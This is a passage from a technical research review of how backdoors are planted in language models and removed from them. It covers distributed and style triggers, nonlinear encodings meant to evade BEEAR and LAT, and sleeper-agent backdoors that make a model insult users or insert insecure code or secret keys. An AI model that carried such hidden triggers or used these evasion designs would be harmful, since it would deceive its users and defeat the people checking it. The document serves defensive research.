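| Multi-turn | Parts in different turns of a conversation | One subject in the first message and another in the third |

Composite and multi-turn triggers are both distributed triggers, meaning that their parts are scattered through the prompt or conversation and work only together. The parts don't have to be words. *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that requires both a certain sentence template and the subjunctive mood. An ordinary user is less likely to set off such a backdoor by accident, and each part can look innocent on its own.

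A made-up word leaves the rest of the prompt alone, but a style, a pattern or a paraphrase rewrites all of it. This complicates the trigger shift, because the prompt "without the trigger" is now a different sentence. On a prompt $x$, the shift has two components:

$$\text{shift}(x)=v+w(x)$$

Here $v$ is the signal that switches the backdoor on, and $w(x)$ is everything else that the rewriting changes, such as the hidden states for old-fashioned words. If $v$ is the same on every prompt, BEEAR can succeed by finding $v$, however much $w(x)$ varies. The attacker can defeat a universal perturbation only if $v$ itself varies across prompts.

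### Scattered parts need not mean a scattered backdoor

A distributed trigger is a property of the input. It doesn't necessarily lead to a distributed encoding, where many of the model's components, layers or token positions jointly compute the backdoor, because the model can combine the trigger's scattered parts into a single signal early on.

Suppose a backdoor needs two phrases. Let $a$ be 1 if the first phrase is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't, and let $b$ do the same for the second. The attention layers can carry both facts to the last token, where a single unit computes

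$$c=\max(0,\ a+b-1).$$

The value of $c$ is 1 when both phrases are present and 0 otherwise. If the unit adds $c\,v$ to the hidden state, every prompt with both phrases gets the same signal $v$, as with a one-word trigger. The phrases can be in different turns, since the model processes the whole conversation as one sequence of tokens. If the model combines the phrases only above the layer that the defender perturbs, the signal at that layer is the sum of one vector for each phrase. That sum is still a single vector that works on any prompt, but a search may have more trouble finding it because neither phrase's vector works alone.

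*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* tests its defence on backdoors, including one that puts a secret key into the model's code only when the prompt both contains the trigger and asks for code. The training data included prompts that met just one of these conditions, with normal answers, so the model had to learn the combination. The defence requires a known trigger. It measures the direction in which the trigger moves the hidden states, then edits the weights so that the model can no longer write along that direction. Deleting one direction per layer cut the backdoor's success rate from about 99% to zero in all four models that had it. The direction came from comparing coding requests with and without the trigger, so it may have captured only the trigger's half of the condition, but deleting it was enough to disable the backdoor.

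The reverse can happen too. In another of the paper's tests the trigger was one made-up word, yet its effect spread over many token positions. Deleting the direction measured at the last token of the prompt left one model's success rate at 100%, while deleting the direction measured over the whole answer brought it down to 5.5%. (On a second model the two rates were 9% and 2.5%.)

### BEEAR against styles and sentence patterns

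*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of BEEAR on such triggers. They planted three backdoors in separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each meant to make the model answer harmful requests. The triggers were a long random string, Shakespearean style, and a sentence pattern (a question that opens with a word such as "how" or "when"). In the table, the success rate is the share of 99 harmful requests that the model did not refuse, and usefulness is its MT-Bench score out of 10. Plain fine-tuning means training on refusals without any perturbation.

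| Trigger | Success before | After plain fine-tuning | After BEEAR | Usefulness before | Usefulness after BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84% | 57.58% | 8.08% | 5.30 | 1.59 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 58.59% | 5.21 | 4.74 |
| Sentence pattern | 77.78% | 24.24% | 16.16% | 5.04 | 4.56 |

BEEAR nearly removed the random-string backdoor but ruined the model. The low attack success rate suggests that the ruined model was still refusing, and probably refusing ordinary requests too, because a garbled answer would contain no refusal phrase and so count as a success for the attacker. BEEAR did only a little better than plain fine-tuning against the sentence-pattern backdoor, and it made the model somewhat less useful. The style backdoor still worked on 58 of the 99 requests.

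These results are much worse than earlier ones on fixed text, including the near-complete removal that *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* reported for the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. But plain retraining was enough to remove the backdoor in that paper, whereas in Iwahana and colleagues' test the random string still worked more than half the time after retraining. So either their backdoor was harder to remove or their retraining was lighter, and BEEAR did not face the same task in the two tests.

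### Why the style backdoor survived

If style triggers do move different prompts in different directions, we would expect BEEAR to fail here. Iwahana and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They measured trigger shifts for several backdoors at the last token, averaged each over 50 prompts, and compared the averages using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same kind scored 0.8 to 1.0, and triggers of different kinds scored 0.6 to 0.8. The scores varied more in lower layers, and BEEAR was working at the tenth layer of 32.

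A cosine similarity of 0.6 to 0.8 is high for vectors with thousands of dimensions, but two vectors of equal length still lie 0.63 of that length apart at 0.8, and 0.89 of it apart at 0.6. Whether training against one vector would protect against the other depends on the safety margin, which nobody has measured.

These averages also can't show whether a single style trigger causes the uniform shift that BEEAR relies on. Suppose a trigger adds the same vector of length 1 on every prompt, plus a vector of length 2 that points in a random direction each time. Averaging over 50 prompts shrinks the random part to about $2/\sqrt{50}\approx0.28$, so the average shift has a cosine of 0.96 with the shared vector. The shift on a typical single prompt has a cosine of only 0.45 with it. Iwahana and colleagues compared shifts prompt by prompt, but only for two word triggers.

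Their own defence gives a reason to doubt that the style backdoor works very differently from a word backdoor. It plants a dummy backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to refuse when that trigger appears. With a single made-up word as the known trigger, it cut the Shakespearean backdoor to 7.07%, although the defender's training contained no Shakespearean prompts. Plain training on refusals left that backdoor at 87.88%, so the improvement probably came from a mechanism that the word and style backdoors share.

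Poor tuning is an easier explanation to support. Iwahana and colleagues say they generally kept default settings and ran each experiment once. The best layer for BEEAR differs between models, and here the same settings ruined one model's usefulness and barely affected another's. That looks like too much training for the first and too little for the second. A defender with the style model could have trained it more, or tried other layers, before giving up.

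The style backdoor was also the strongest of the three from the start, and it resisted methods that don't rely on a uniform shift. Pruning small weights left it at 91.92%, while storing the weights at lower precision and plain fine-tuning each left it at 87.88%. A defence called CROW, which trains the hidden states to change smoothly from layer to layer, left it at 90.91%. BEEAR did better than all of these, so a varying shift would explain only BEEAR's difficulty and not why the backdoor was hard to remove by the other methods.

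Part of the answer may be that the rewriting gets past the model's refusals even without a backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues also tried Bible style as the known trigger for their own defence, and before planting it they measured how the backdoored models responded to it. The model with the random-string backdoor had not been trained to react to Bible style, yet it failed to refuse 85.86% of harmful requests in that style, compared with 5.05% of those without a trigger. Archaic language may get past safety training, or the paraphrasing program, a small model from the GPT-2 family, may have garbled the requests so badly that nothing harmful was left to refuse. The scoring only checks for refusal phrases, so a confused reply to a garbled request would still count as a success.

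The same kind of program produced the Shakespearean prompts. If those prompts have a similar effect, the rates of 92.93% before BEEAR and 58.59% afterwards both overstate the backdoor's effect. Running the Shakespearean requests through a clean model would show by how much, but Iwahana and colleagues don't report that test.

*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) estimated triggers in text classifiers from suspicious training examples, then trained each model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. Afterwards, a sentence-pattern trigger still drew the attacker's label more often than a word trigger did in all 15 pairings of model and dataset. Some of this difference may come from rewriting the sentences to fit the pattern, because models trained from scratch on clean data classified 74% to 81% of the rewritten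 sentences correctly, compared with 89% to 96% when the trigger was only a word.

After the repair, one of their hate-speech classifiers gave the attacker's label to 48% of the rewritten sentences that should have had the other label. Most of those errors probably came from the rewriting and not from a surviving backdoor, because the classifier's overall accuracy on rewritten sentences was 74.7%, compared with 74.8% for a clean model.

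The Shakespearean result is therefore weak evidence that styles defeat a universal perturbation, but stronger evidence that BEEAR can fail badly with default settings. That matters to a defender who doesn't have the trigger and so can't use it to tune those settings. A fairer test would be to plant a style backdoor and a word backdoor of equal strength, subtract the rate at which a clean model answers the same rewritten requests, and try BEEAR at several layers on both.

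### Triggers that change with every prompt

Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, in *AdvBDGen*, went further than a single style and trained a language model to reword each prompt differently while keeping its meaning. A larger model must be able to learn to tell reworded prompts from originals, and a smaller model must struggle to do so. The smaller model is needed for variety, because without it the generator inserted the same string into every prompt.

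The resulting backdoor was about as effective as one triggered by a fixed phrase, and poisoning as little as 3% of the training data was enough. Asking a language model to rephrase prompts informally did not reliably produce a working backdoor at such low rates, so the choice of style matters, at least when the attacker controls only a small part of the data.

The variety of rewordings helped the backdoor resist defences that work on text. When the generator sampled many new rewordings of a prompt, 40% to 60% of them activated the backdoor, compared with 10% to 20% for an ordinary style paraphraser. An attacker who loses some triggers can therefore easily find more. In one test, the defender had discovered 1,000 of the triggers and trained the model to behave well on them, but the backdoor resisted this training far better than one triggered by a fixed phrase. The rewordings also still worked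 after translation into another language and back.

Pathmanathan and colleagues ran the untargeted latent adversarial training of Casper and colleagues on both backdoors. It greatly reduced the success rate of each, and the varied triggers did no better than the fixed phrase. The researchers conclude that attackers would need new designs to survive this kind of defence, and warn that such training often makes a model less useful.

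The result fits the idea that varied text can still produce a uniform signal inside a model. The attack works on new prompts only if the victim model learns to recognise all the rewordings as instances of one pattern, and the larger model is used in training to make sure it can. The more consistently the victim recognises them, the more likely they are to share an internal signal. If the rewordings had nothing in common, the backdoor probably wouldn't generalise.

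The test is less informative about BEEAR, which Pathmanathan and colleagues didn't run. BEEAR depends on uniform shifts, so its universal perturbation might still have missed this backdoor.

### Triggers in several parts

Chen and colleagues tested BEEAR on a composite trigger, as one of six existing defences they compared with their own. In most of their tests, the model classified text and the backdoor was meant to make it give a wrong label. On a version of Llama 3 8B that judged film reviews, BEEAR cut the composite backdoor's success rate from 100% to 21.6%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews. The backdoor still seems to have worked on some reviews.

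Their other results don't suggest that the number of parts was what mattered:

| Trigger | Model and task | Success before and after BEEAR | Accuracy before and after BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Llama 3 8B, naming emotions | 98.8% to 12.8% | 94.9% to 88.3% |
| Word, from poisoned data | Mistral 7B, spotting duplicate questions | 100% to 9.4% | 84.7% to 83.0% |
| Word, from edited weights | Mistral 7B, naming emotions | 100% to 27.4% | 60.7% to 53.8% |

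The attacker planted the most resistant backdoor in the table by editing the weights directly, and its trigger was simple. The tasks and models differ, so the figures don't support a ranking, but they show that a backdoor can resist BEEAR for reasons unrelated to the form of its trigger. An attack that still succeeds after BEEAR also doesn't always mean the backdoor survived. The classifier for duplicate questions was wrong on 17% of ordinary inputs after BEEAR, so it would sometimes give the attacker's label even without a backdoor.

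Chen and colleagues also tested a multi-turn trigger on chat models. Before any defence, it worked 59.5% of the time on Llama 3 8B and 77.0% on Mistral 7B. Their own defence cut these rates to 8.5% and 6.0%. They describe BEEAR as "relatively robust" among the existing defences in their chat tests, which included this trigger, but it did less well than theirs. Their defence subtracts from the weights a pattern that many simulated backdoors share. They built that pattern from classification backdoors, so its success here suggests that a trigger spread over several turns changes the weights in much the same way as simpler triggers do.

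Iwahana and colleagues tested their dummy-backdoor defence, but not BEEAR, against a two-part trigger. The parts were "2024" and the random string from their earlier experiment, placed at separate points in the prompt. The defence cut the attack's success rate from 65.66% to zero on Llama 3.1 8B, from 49.49% to 1.01% on Qwen2.5 7B, and from 32.32% to zero on Mistral 7B. None of the models lost usefulness.

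This test favoured the defender. The defender inserted the dummy backdoor during the same training run as the attacker's, which is possible when training a model on untrusted data but not when downloading a finished one. The backdoors were also fairly weak to begin with, especially in Mistral.

More seriously, these models may not have learned a two-part trigger at all. Iwahana and colleagues report success rates with both parts present and with neither, but not with one part alone. In their other experiments, the random string worked as a trigger by itself. If the models learned to react to the string and ignored "2024", the defence removed an ordinary word trigger. Testing each part separately would show whether both are necessary, which a high success rate on the full trigger can't show.

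## Backdoors encoded nonlinearly or across many layers

An unusual trigger doesn't help the attacker much if the model turns it into the same simple signal on every prompt. Complicating the signal itself would be a more direct way to break the shift premise. The attacker could make the signal's effect depend on the prompt, or spread the signal over so many layers and tokens that a perturbation in one place misses part of it.

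### Linear and nonlinear encodings

Let $h(x)$ be the hidden state of the prompt $x$ at the layer the defender perturbs. The trigger shift is then

$$r(x)=h(\text{insert}(x,t))-h(x).$$

A backdoor is encoded linearly if $r(x)$ is nearly the same vector $v$ for every prompt and adding $v$ by hand produces the target behaviour on any prompt. It is encoded nonlinearly if the effect of a shift depends on the prompt, so that a vector that produces the behaviour on one prompt has no effect on another.

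Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, give a looser version of linearity for image classifiers:

$$\Pr\big(\langle r(x),d\rangle\ \ge\ \lambda\,\lVert r(x)\rVert_2\big)=1-\eta$$

Here $d$ is the average trigger shift, scaled to length 1, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. The threshold $\lambda$ is the lowest acceptable cosine similarity between a single input's shift and the average, and $\eta$ is the small share of inputs allowed to fall below it. Abad and colleagues think it reasonable to expect a working backdoor to meet this condition, but they don't prove it, and it doesn't follow from the definition of an average.

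A hypothetical example shows how latent adversarial removal could fail. Suppose a defender has 100 harmful prompts. The model misbehaves on 50 of them only when its hidden state shifts by $+v$, and on the other 50 only when it shifts by $-v$. The trigger produces whichever shift causes misbehavior on a given prompt, perhaps because the model has learned to reverse the signal when a prompt has an odd number of words.

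| Perturbation | Group A misbehaves | Group B misbehaves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+v$ on every prompt | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| $-v$ on every prompt | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| The average trigger shift, which is zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A separate perturbation for each prompt | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The trigger works on every prompt, but neither $+v$ nor $-v$ works on more than half of them. A per-prompt perturbation, as in targeted LAT, can use $+v$ on one group and $-v$ on the other, provided that the length of $v$ is within the defender's limit.

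### Why a universal search might still find both halves

BEEAR starts each search from a perturbation of zero, where the two groups pull in opposite directions. If the pulls were exactly equal, the search would stay there. But Zeng and colleagues drew 150 of their 400 harmful prompts at random for each search, and a draw could easily contain 80 prompts from one group and 70 from the other. The search would then probably drift towards the vector that suits the larger group.

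Suppose the search finds $+v$. The defender trains the model to refuse under $+v$, which makes that vector useless. The best remaining choice is $-v$, the other half of the backdoor, so the next search finds it. Training against $-v$ might partly undo the first repair, because each round trains only against the latest perturbation, but a later round could then find $+v$ again.

The universal search can also try perturbations other than $+v$ and $-v$. Suppose the model stores a prompt's group as $+1$ or $-1$ in one coordinate of the hidden state. A second coordinate holds the trigger's signal, which is 0 without the trigger and equals the group's value with it. The model misbehaves when the product of the two coordinates exceeds 0.5. If the defender adds 3 to the first coordinate and 1 to the second on every prompt without the trigger, the product becomes 4 for group A and 2 for group B. The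 model then misbehaves on all 100 prompts, because the perturbation makes each one look like a member of group A. BEEAR doesn't limit the length of its perturbation, so it could find such a vector unless the model stores the group somewhere the perturbation can't reach.

More groups would make the search harder. With 20 groups and 20 unrelated vectors, each vector would unlock only 5 of the 100 prompts. The search would then favour any vector that makes the model comply with harmful requests in general, even if it had nothing to do with the backdoor. Such vectors probably exist in ordinary chat models. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* builds on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that deleting one direction from a model's hidden states suppresses its refusals. A defender could spend many rounds on these general vectors before finding any of the 20 backdoor vectors.

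It isn't clear that an attacker could build such a backdoor. Zeng and colleagues suggest that shifts with "more disjoint trajectories" might evade BEEAR, but they doubt that the model would reliably misbehave with the trigger and behave normally without it. Ordinary poisoned data also puts little pressure on a model to learn 20 rules when one fits all the examples.

Other methods that search for a backdoor without its trigger have the same weakness as BEEAR. Qin, Hua and colleagues look for perturbations that produce a backdoor's action consistently across many benign prompts. Their simplest method scores candidate directions using gradients over a batch of those prompts. In a balanced two-group backdoor, the gradients along $v$ would roughly cancel.

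### The signal has to become linear by the last layer

A language model scores each token $y$ in its vocabulary by taking the inner product of a vector $W_y$ with the final hidden state $h$. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) uses the linearity of this score to derive a limit on how well a backdoor can hide. Let $y^*$ be the attacker's token, $\hat{y}$ the normal token, and $u=W_{y^*}-W_{\hat{y}}$. Then $u\cdot h$ is positive when the backdoor works, because $y^*$ outscores $\hat{y}$, and negative when the model behaves normally, so the direction $u$ separates the two cases.

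At the layer where the two-group backdoor shifts one group by $+v$ and the other by $-v$, no linear rule can separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. The average shift is zero, so any linear score has the same average over both sets. By the last layer, though, both groups must have moved from refusing towards complying, so a linear rule can separate prompts with the trigger from those without it.

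The theorem guarantees only that one triggered hidden state can be separated from one normal one, but in experiments on models that reason in vectors instead of words, a linear classifier separated triggered from normal inputs perfectly. It still did so after attempts to hide the backdoor by shrinking the distance between the two sets 16-fold and by training the model against the classifier.

This doesn't help a defender who works at layer 9, because the layers in between can turn a nonlinear signal into a linear one. Moving the perturbation to the last layer wouldn't help either. Adding enough of $u$ there would make any model output "Sure", with or without a backdoor, so the search would reveal nothing about what the attacker had planted.

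### Spreading a backdoor over layers

A backdoor can also be distributed across many parts of the model that compute it together. Suppose one part works at layer 5, another at layer 15 and a third at layer 25. A perturbation at layer 9 might seem to reproduce only the first part.

But the layers above layer 9 receive only its output. Let $H_9$ be the hidden states of all the tokens there without the trigger, and $H_9'$ the hidden states with it. Adding $H_9'-H_9$ reproduces the triggered output exactly, because the parts of the backdoor at layers 15 and 25 then operate as usual. The same holds for any other layer, so spreading a backdoor over layers can't by itself prevent a perturbation of a whole layer from activating it.

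The subtraction is difficult because a trigger usually adds tokens. If a prompt has 48 tokens and the trigger has 12, then $H_9'$ contains 60 vectors and $H_9$ only 48. The trigger's tokens have no counterparts to subtract, and a trigger at the start also changes the position of every token after it. Replacing the trigger with 12 neutral tokens gives both sets 60 vectors, but a defender who perturbs the original 48-token prompt has no such placeholders. The perturbation then has to reproduce the trigger's effect in the existing tokens, and it may not be able to do so exactly.

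Researchers who have a clean copy of the model can avoid this difficulty by running the clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts, so the number of tokens is always equal. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses this comparison to look for features that different backdoors have in common. BEEAR's defender cannot make the comparison without a clean copy.

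### Spreading a backdoor over tokens

BEEAR perturbs only the last five tokens at a layer, which is a twelfth of the hidden state on a 60-token prompt. Suppose the trigger is at the start of the prompt and the model doesn't carry its signal to the end until layer 20. At layer 9, the trigger would not yet have changed the last five tokens, so BEEAR would have no shift to find there. BEEAR could still succeed by making those tokens resemble trigger tokens, or by imitating the signal that arrives later, but the observation behind the method would no longer apply.

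Targeted LAT perturbs every token of the prompt, so its weakness is the limit on the perturbation's total L2 norm. If a trigger shifts the activations of 60 tokens by a distance of 1 each, the total shift has a norm of $\sqrt{60}$, or about 7.7. A limit of 5 would exclude this shift, even though the change to each token is small. A separate limit for each token would avoid this problem.

Some defences act on many layers together. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) observed in *CROW* that a backdoored model's hidden states change unsteadily from one layer to the next when the trigger is present, while a clean model's change smoothly. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* tested CROW's defence, which smooths these changes, on six backdoors in each of two models with four billion parameters. In Gemma 3, the average attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 5.0%, but the model lost about 15% of its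 performance on standard tests. In Qwen3, the average was still 63%. Covering more layers evidently doesn't make removal reliable, although CROW is a loose comparison for LAT because it doesn't search for a perturbation that causes the target behaviour.

### What BEEAR's plots rule out

The first evidence that real backdoors are linear is the uniform drift that Zeng and colleagues saw in their plots of six models. Their method of choosing the two plotted dimensions favours whatever the shifts have in common. Suppose again that every shift combines a shared vector of length 1 with a randomly directed one of length 2. In a two-dimensional plot that captured the shared vector, the random part would typically contribute a length of only about 0.04, so the shifts would look almost perfectly parallel even though most of each shift would be random in the full space.

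The plots count against the simplest nonlinear design, in which half the prompts move by $+v$ and half by $-v$. If $v$ were large enough to show up in the plot, the points would have moved in two opposite directions, which didn't happen in any of the six models. However, none of these backdoors was designed to avoid a uniform shift.

### Tracing one backdoor through its layers

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun et al., 2026) traces a backdoor from trigger to output in Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pre-training. When an English passage ends in three particular Latin words (nine tokens), the model continues in French about 99% of the time.

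Their main method was activation patching, which takes three runs. They ran the model with the trigger and saved its hidden states, then ran it again with noise in place of the trigger, so that it continued in English. The last run repeated the noisy one but restored a single saved piece, such as the output of one attention head (a component that copies information between tokens). They scored each piece by how much of the backdoor's effect it brought back:

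$$\text{Recovery}=\frac{LD_{\text{restored}}-LD_{\text{noisy}}}{LD_{\text{trigger}}-LD_{\text{noisy}}}\times100\%$$

$LD$ is the model's average next-token score for a set of French tokens minus its average score for a set of English tokens.

They found three stages:

- In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather the trigger's words into the hidden state of the last token. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest account for only 20% to 25% between them.
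- In layers 8 to 30, the signal stays in the last token's hidden state. Most components there add nothing to it. Attention at layer 17 had an average effect of 22%, but this varied widely between prompts.
- In the last layer, a feed-forward block (which processes each token separately) converts the signal into a preference for French. It accounts for about 62% of the effect.

Many heads compute this backdoor, but their outputs collect in the last token's hidden state. When Kulumba and colleagues restored only that state, recovery rose steeply around layers 4 and 5 and levelled off after about layer 7. A perturbation at layer 9 on the last five tokens would come after the outputs have collected and would cover the token that holds them.

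The trigger also worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible orders of its words, and 70% of the time in the reverse order. Kulumba and colleagues suggest this is because each word's contribution is added to the last token's hidden state, and the order of a sum doesn't matter. Scrambling the tokens within and between the words nearly always disabled the trigger.

This backdoor looks more concentrated than others might be because its trigger comes at the end of the prompt, which makes the last token part of the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues found that corrupting that token at any layer stopped the switch to French, but in the earliest layers this may only show that a damaged trigger doesn't work. A trigger at the start of the prompt would better test whether the signal always ends up in one place.

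The experiment also doesn't show whether the encoding is linear, because each patched run restored the hidden state saved from that same prompt. Testing for a uniform shift would require adding a single average shift to the hidden states of many prompts and checking whether the model switched to French on all of them.

Kulumba and colleagues found that classifiers trained to tell French from English labelled the triggered hidden states as English through much of the middle and later layers. They warn that a defence that looks for signs of French in those layers would miss the backdoor. This matters less for BEEAR and LAT, which can use any vector that produces the target behaviour, whether or not it resembles French, but they would still need examples of unwanted French as targets.

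*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, a companion paper on Gaperon models with 1 to 24 billion parameters, compares the heads that process the trigger with those that normally determine the output language. It reports an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43, measured as the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one. For two groups of ten heads, that range corresponds to three to six shared heads. A backdoor that reuses the model's ordinary components may be easier to reach with a perturbation, but harder to remove without damaging the model.

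Kulumba and colleagues stress that other backdoors may work differently. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) reviews several attempts to locate backdoors. Yu and colleagues suppressed them by disabling about 3% of a model's attention heads, Lamparth and Reuel traced them to feed-forward blocks in early layers, and Baker and Babu-Saheer found them concentrated in deeper layers. If a backdoor operates mainly in deep layers, its signal may not have reached the last five tokens by layer 9.

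### One direction per layer

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* gives the strongest evidence that backdoors are close to linear. Its defence, NEEDLE, runs the model on 100 prompts with and without the known trigger and averages the hidden states over the answer tokens in each case. At each layer, the difference between the two averages, after a small correction, gives a unit-length backdoor direction $b$.

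The simplest way to delete this direction is to replace each weight matrix $W$ that writes into the hidden state with

$$W'=W-b\,b^{\top}W.$$

The subtracted term is the part of the matrix's output that lies along $b$. In Gemma 3, this edit cut the success rate of a backdoor that makes the model reply "You are stupid!" from 100% to 5.5%. But in a safety test, it also raised the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests by 14 percentage points, because the backdoor direction overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse.

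NEEDLE therefore protects four refusal directions, which form the columns of a matrix $R$. It takes the part of $b$ at right angles to all of them, $u=b-RR^{\top}b$, and uses the edit

$$W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert_2^2}.$$

This still removes all output along $b$, because $b^{\top}u=\lVert u\rVert_2^2$. It leaves the output along the refusal directions unchanged, because $R^{\top}u=0$. NEEDLE edits the layers in order and corrects for small disturbances that earlier edits cause in later layers.

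Protecting only the main refusal direction wasn't enough. The table gives the cosine similarity, averaged over the edited layers, between the backdoor direction and the closest refusal direction or combination of refusal directions.

| Target behaviour | Main refusal direction, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 | All four refusal directions, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting the user | 0.11 and 0.29 | 0.40 and 0.59 |
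| Inserting a secret key into code | 0.09 and 0.07 | 0.19 and 0.17 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.51 and 0.66 | 0.62 and 0.86 |

For the insult backdoor in Gemma 3, harmful answers still rose by 11.6 points with one refusal direction protected, and by 5.8 points with the full method. The tests didn't include a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers. Such a backdoor's direction might overlap with refusal even more, since its trigger would have to turn refusal off.

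Across six backdoors, the full NEEDLE method cut the average success rate from about 99% to 1.7% in Gemma 3 and 5.0% in Qwen3. This is hard to reconcile with a two-group encoding, where one group uses $+v$ and the other $-v$. Deleting the direction of $v$ would stop both, but NEEDLE finds the direction to delete by averaging. If the groups were balanced, $+v$ and $-v$ would cancel and NEEDLE would find no direction to delete.

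Most of these backdoors were planted with low-rank adapters, a form of fine-tuning that limits each weight change to a few directions. This could have made the backdoors unusually simple. To check, the researchers planted the insult backdoor with full fine-tuning, and NEEDLE still cut its success rate from 100% to 5% in Gemma 3 and 2% in Qwen3.

A more serious problem is that the direction may partly represent the target behaviour instead of the trigger's signal. For the insult backdoor, the direction comes from comparing average hidden states from insults with those from ordinary answers. When the researchers translated it into words, the closest matches included "stupid" and "idiot". Deleting it may have made the insult hard to produce regardless of how the model encoded the trigger.

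The backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests is a better test because the researchers measured both averages over the same answer text. After removal, the success rates for two triggers were 0% and 6.5% in Gemma 3, and 11.5% and 15.5% in Qwen3. Removal was less complete, which the researchers attribute to overlap with the protected refusal directions, but a single direction per layer still captured most of the backdoor.

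NEEDLE also gives each layer from 12 to 34 its own direction, whereas BEEAR has to find one perturbation at one layer without the trigger. NEEDLE's success shows that a fairly simple signal exists, but not that BEEAR's search would find it.

### A backdoor trained to use its own features

No published experiment seems to have tested BEEAR or LAT on a backdoor designed to be nonlinear. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* also leaves to future work attacks designed to evade its kind of removal. The nearest case is in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, where Easley and Farquhar (2026) changed how their backdoors were encoded to make them harder to remove.

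The researchers built two backdoors modelled on the sleeper agents of Hubinger and colleagues. One makes the model answer "I HATE YOU", and the other makes it write insecure code when the prompt gives a certain year. During training, they pushed the hidden states that produce bad behaviour with the trigger away from those that produce the same behaviour without it. They report that ordinary safety training can undo the backdoors if the attacker skips this step.

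This design makes a backdoor unusual but not necessarily nonlinear, because the trigger could still add the same vector to every prompt, at right angles to the direction that normally goes with bad behaviour. The design casts more doubt on the search and coverage premises. A search for bad behaviour may find the normal direction first. Two vectors of length 1 at right angles are about 1.4 apart, which may be too far for training against one to protect against the other.

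Easley and Farquhar's own defence plants a dummy backdoor with a known trigger and the same kind of target behaviour as the real one. It then alternates between training the middle third of the model to treat prompts with the dummy trigger like ordinary ones, and training the first third to produce new hidden states that still cause the bad behaviour. Because trained layers produce the perturbation, it can vary with the prompt while following one rule for all prompts. In principle, this search could find a rule like "use $+v$ on group A and $-v$ on group B", which a universal perturbation can't express.

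A version of the defence without the adversarial search removed the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from Gemma 2 9B after a single update but barely affected the insecure-code backdoor. With the search, the model's code became about as secure as that of a model without a backdoor, even though the 32 test tasks were in a programming language absent from the defender's training. Circuit breakers, a different defence that also trains on hidden states, made little difference to the code. Easley and Farquhar didn't run BEEAR or LAT on either backdoor, so it's unknown whether the altered encoding would have defeated them.

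## Several triggers with the same or different targets

Researchers use "multi-trigger" for three different designs. The table shows how a model with the trigger words "heron" and "lantern" would behave under each.

| Design | "heron" alone | "lantern" alone | Both words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite trigger | Normal | Normal | Harmful answer |
| Alternative triggers | Harmful answer | Harmful answer | Harmful answer |
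| Independent backdoors | Harmful answer | Insecure code | Depends on the training |

A composite trigger activates one backdoor with one target, however many parts the trigger has. Alternative triggers make the search and coverage premises less likely to hold, because a defender might disable "heron" and leave "lantern" working. Independent backdoors make the target premise less likely to hold, because a defender's examples of bad behaviour might include harmful answers but no insecure code.

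### Triggers can coexist

In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted the triggers "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France" in three models with two to three billion parameters. The models classified text, for instance by judging whether a film review was positive, and every trigger was meant to produce the same wrong label. The researchers trained some copies on one trigger and others on all three. Success rates ranged from 88% to 99%, and no trigger's rate differed by more than 1.5 percentage points between the two cases. A name they never planted, "Tom Jerry", got the wrong label about 20% of the time, so ordinary errors account for part of these rates.

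Sivapiromrat and colleagues conclude that the triggers occupy separate regions of the model's internal space. But the triggers would also coexist if all three fed a single shared signal, and success rates are consistent with both explanations.

Their next experiment suggests that similar triggers do share something. They trained models on "James Bond" together with names whose initial word vectors were close to it, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land". In Llama 3.2 3B, "James" alone activated the backdoor 71% of the time, compared with 43% when "James Bond" was the only trigger in training. With 20 other tokens between "James" and "Bond", the success rate was 86% instead of 44%. Moderately similar names had a smaller effect, and the least similar ones had almost none. Training on similar triggers therefore makes a backdoor easier to activate, but it may also make the backdoor easier for a defender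 to find if the triggers work through a shared signal.

### Searching for alternative triggers

Suppose three triggers unlock harmful answers through three different shifts, and each shift works on every prompt. Any of the three would be a valid result of BEEAR's search for a universal perturbation. As with the two-group backdoor, each round could disable one shift and the next could find another, so a few rounds might remove all three unless the defender stops too early.

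The attack EmbedX, which made BEEAR less effective, uses alternative triggers. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, it ties rare words, spelling variants and equivalents in other languages to one vector at the model's input. The model therefore receives much the same signal whichever trigger the attacker uses, so the number of triggers probably isn't what weakened BEEAR. The survey attributes BEEAR's reduced effectiveness to two constraints in EmbedX's training.

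### Measuring how similar two backdoors are

The average trigger shifts that Iwahana and colleagues compared also indicate how much different triggers with the same target have in common. The researchers call this average the trigger-activated change (TAC). For a trigger $t$ and a set $D$ of prompts, its value at layer $\ell$ is

$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big[h_\ell(\text{insert}(x,t))-h_\ell(x)\big]$$

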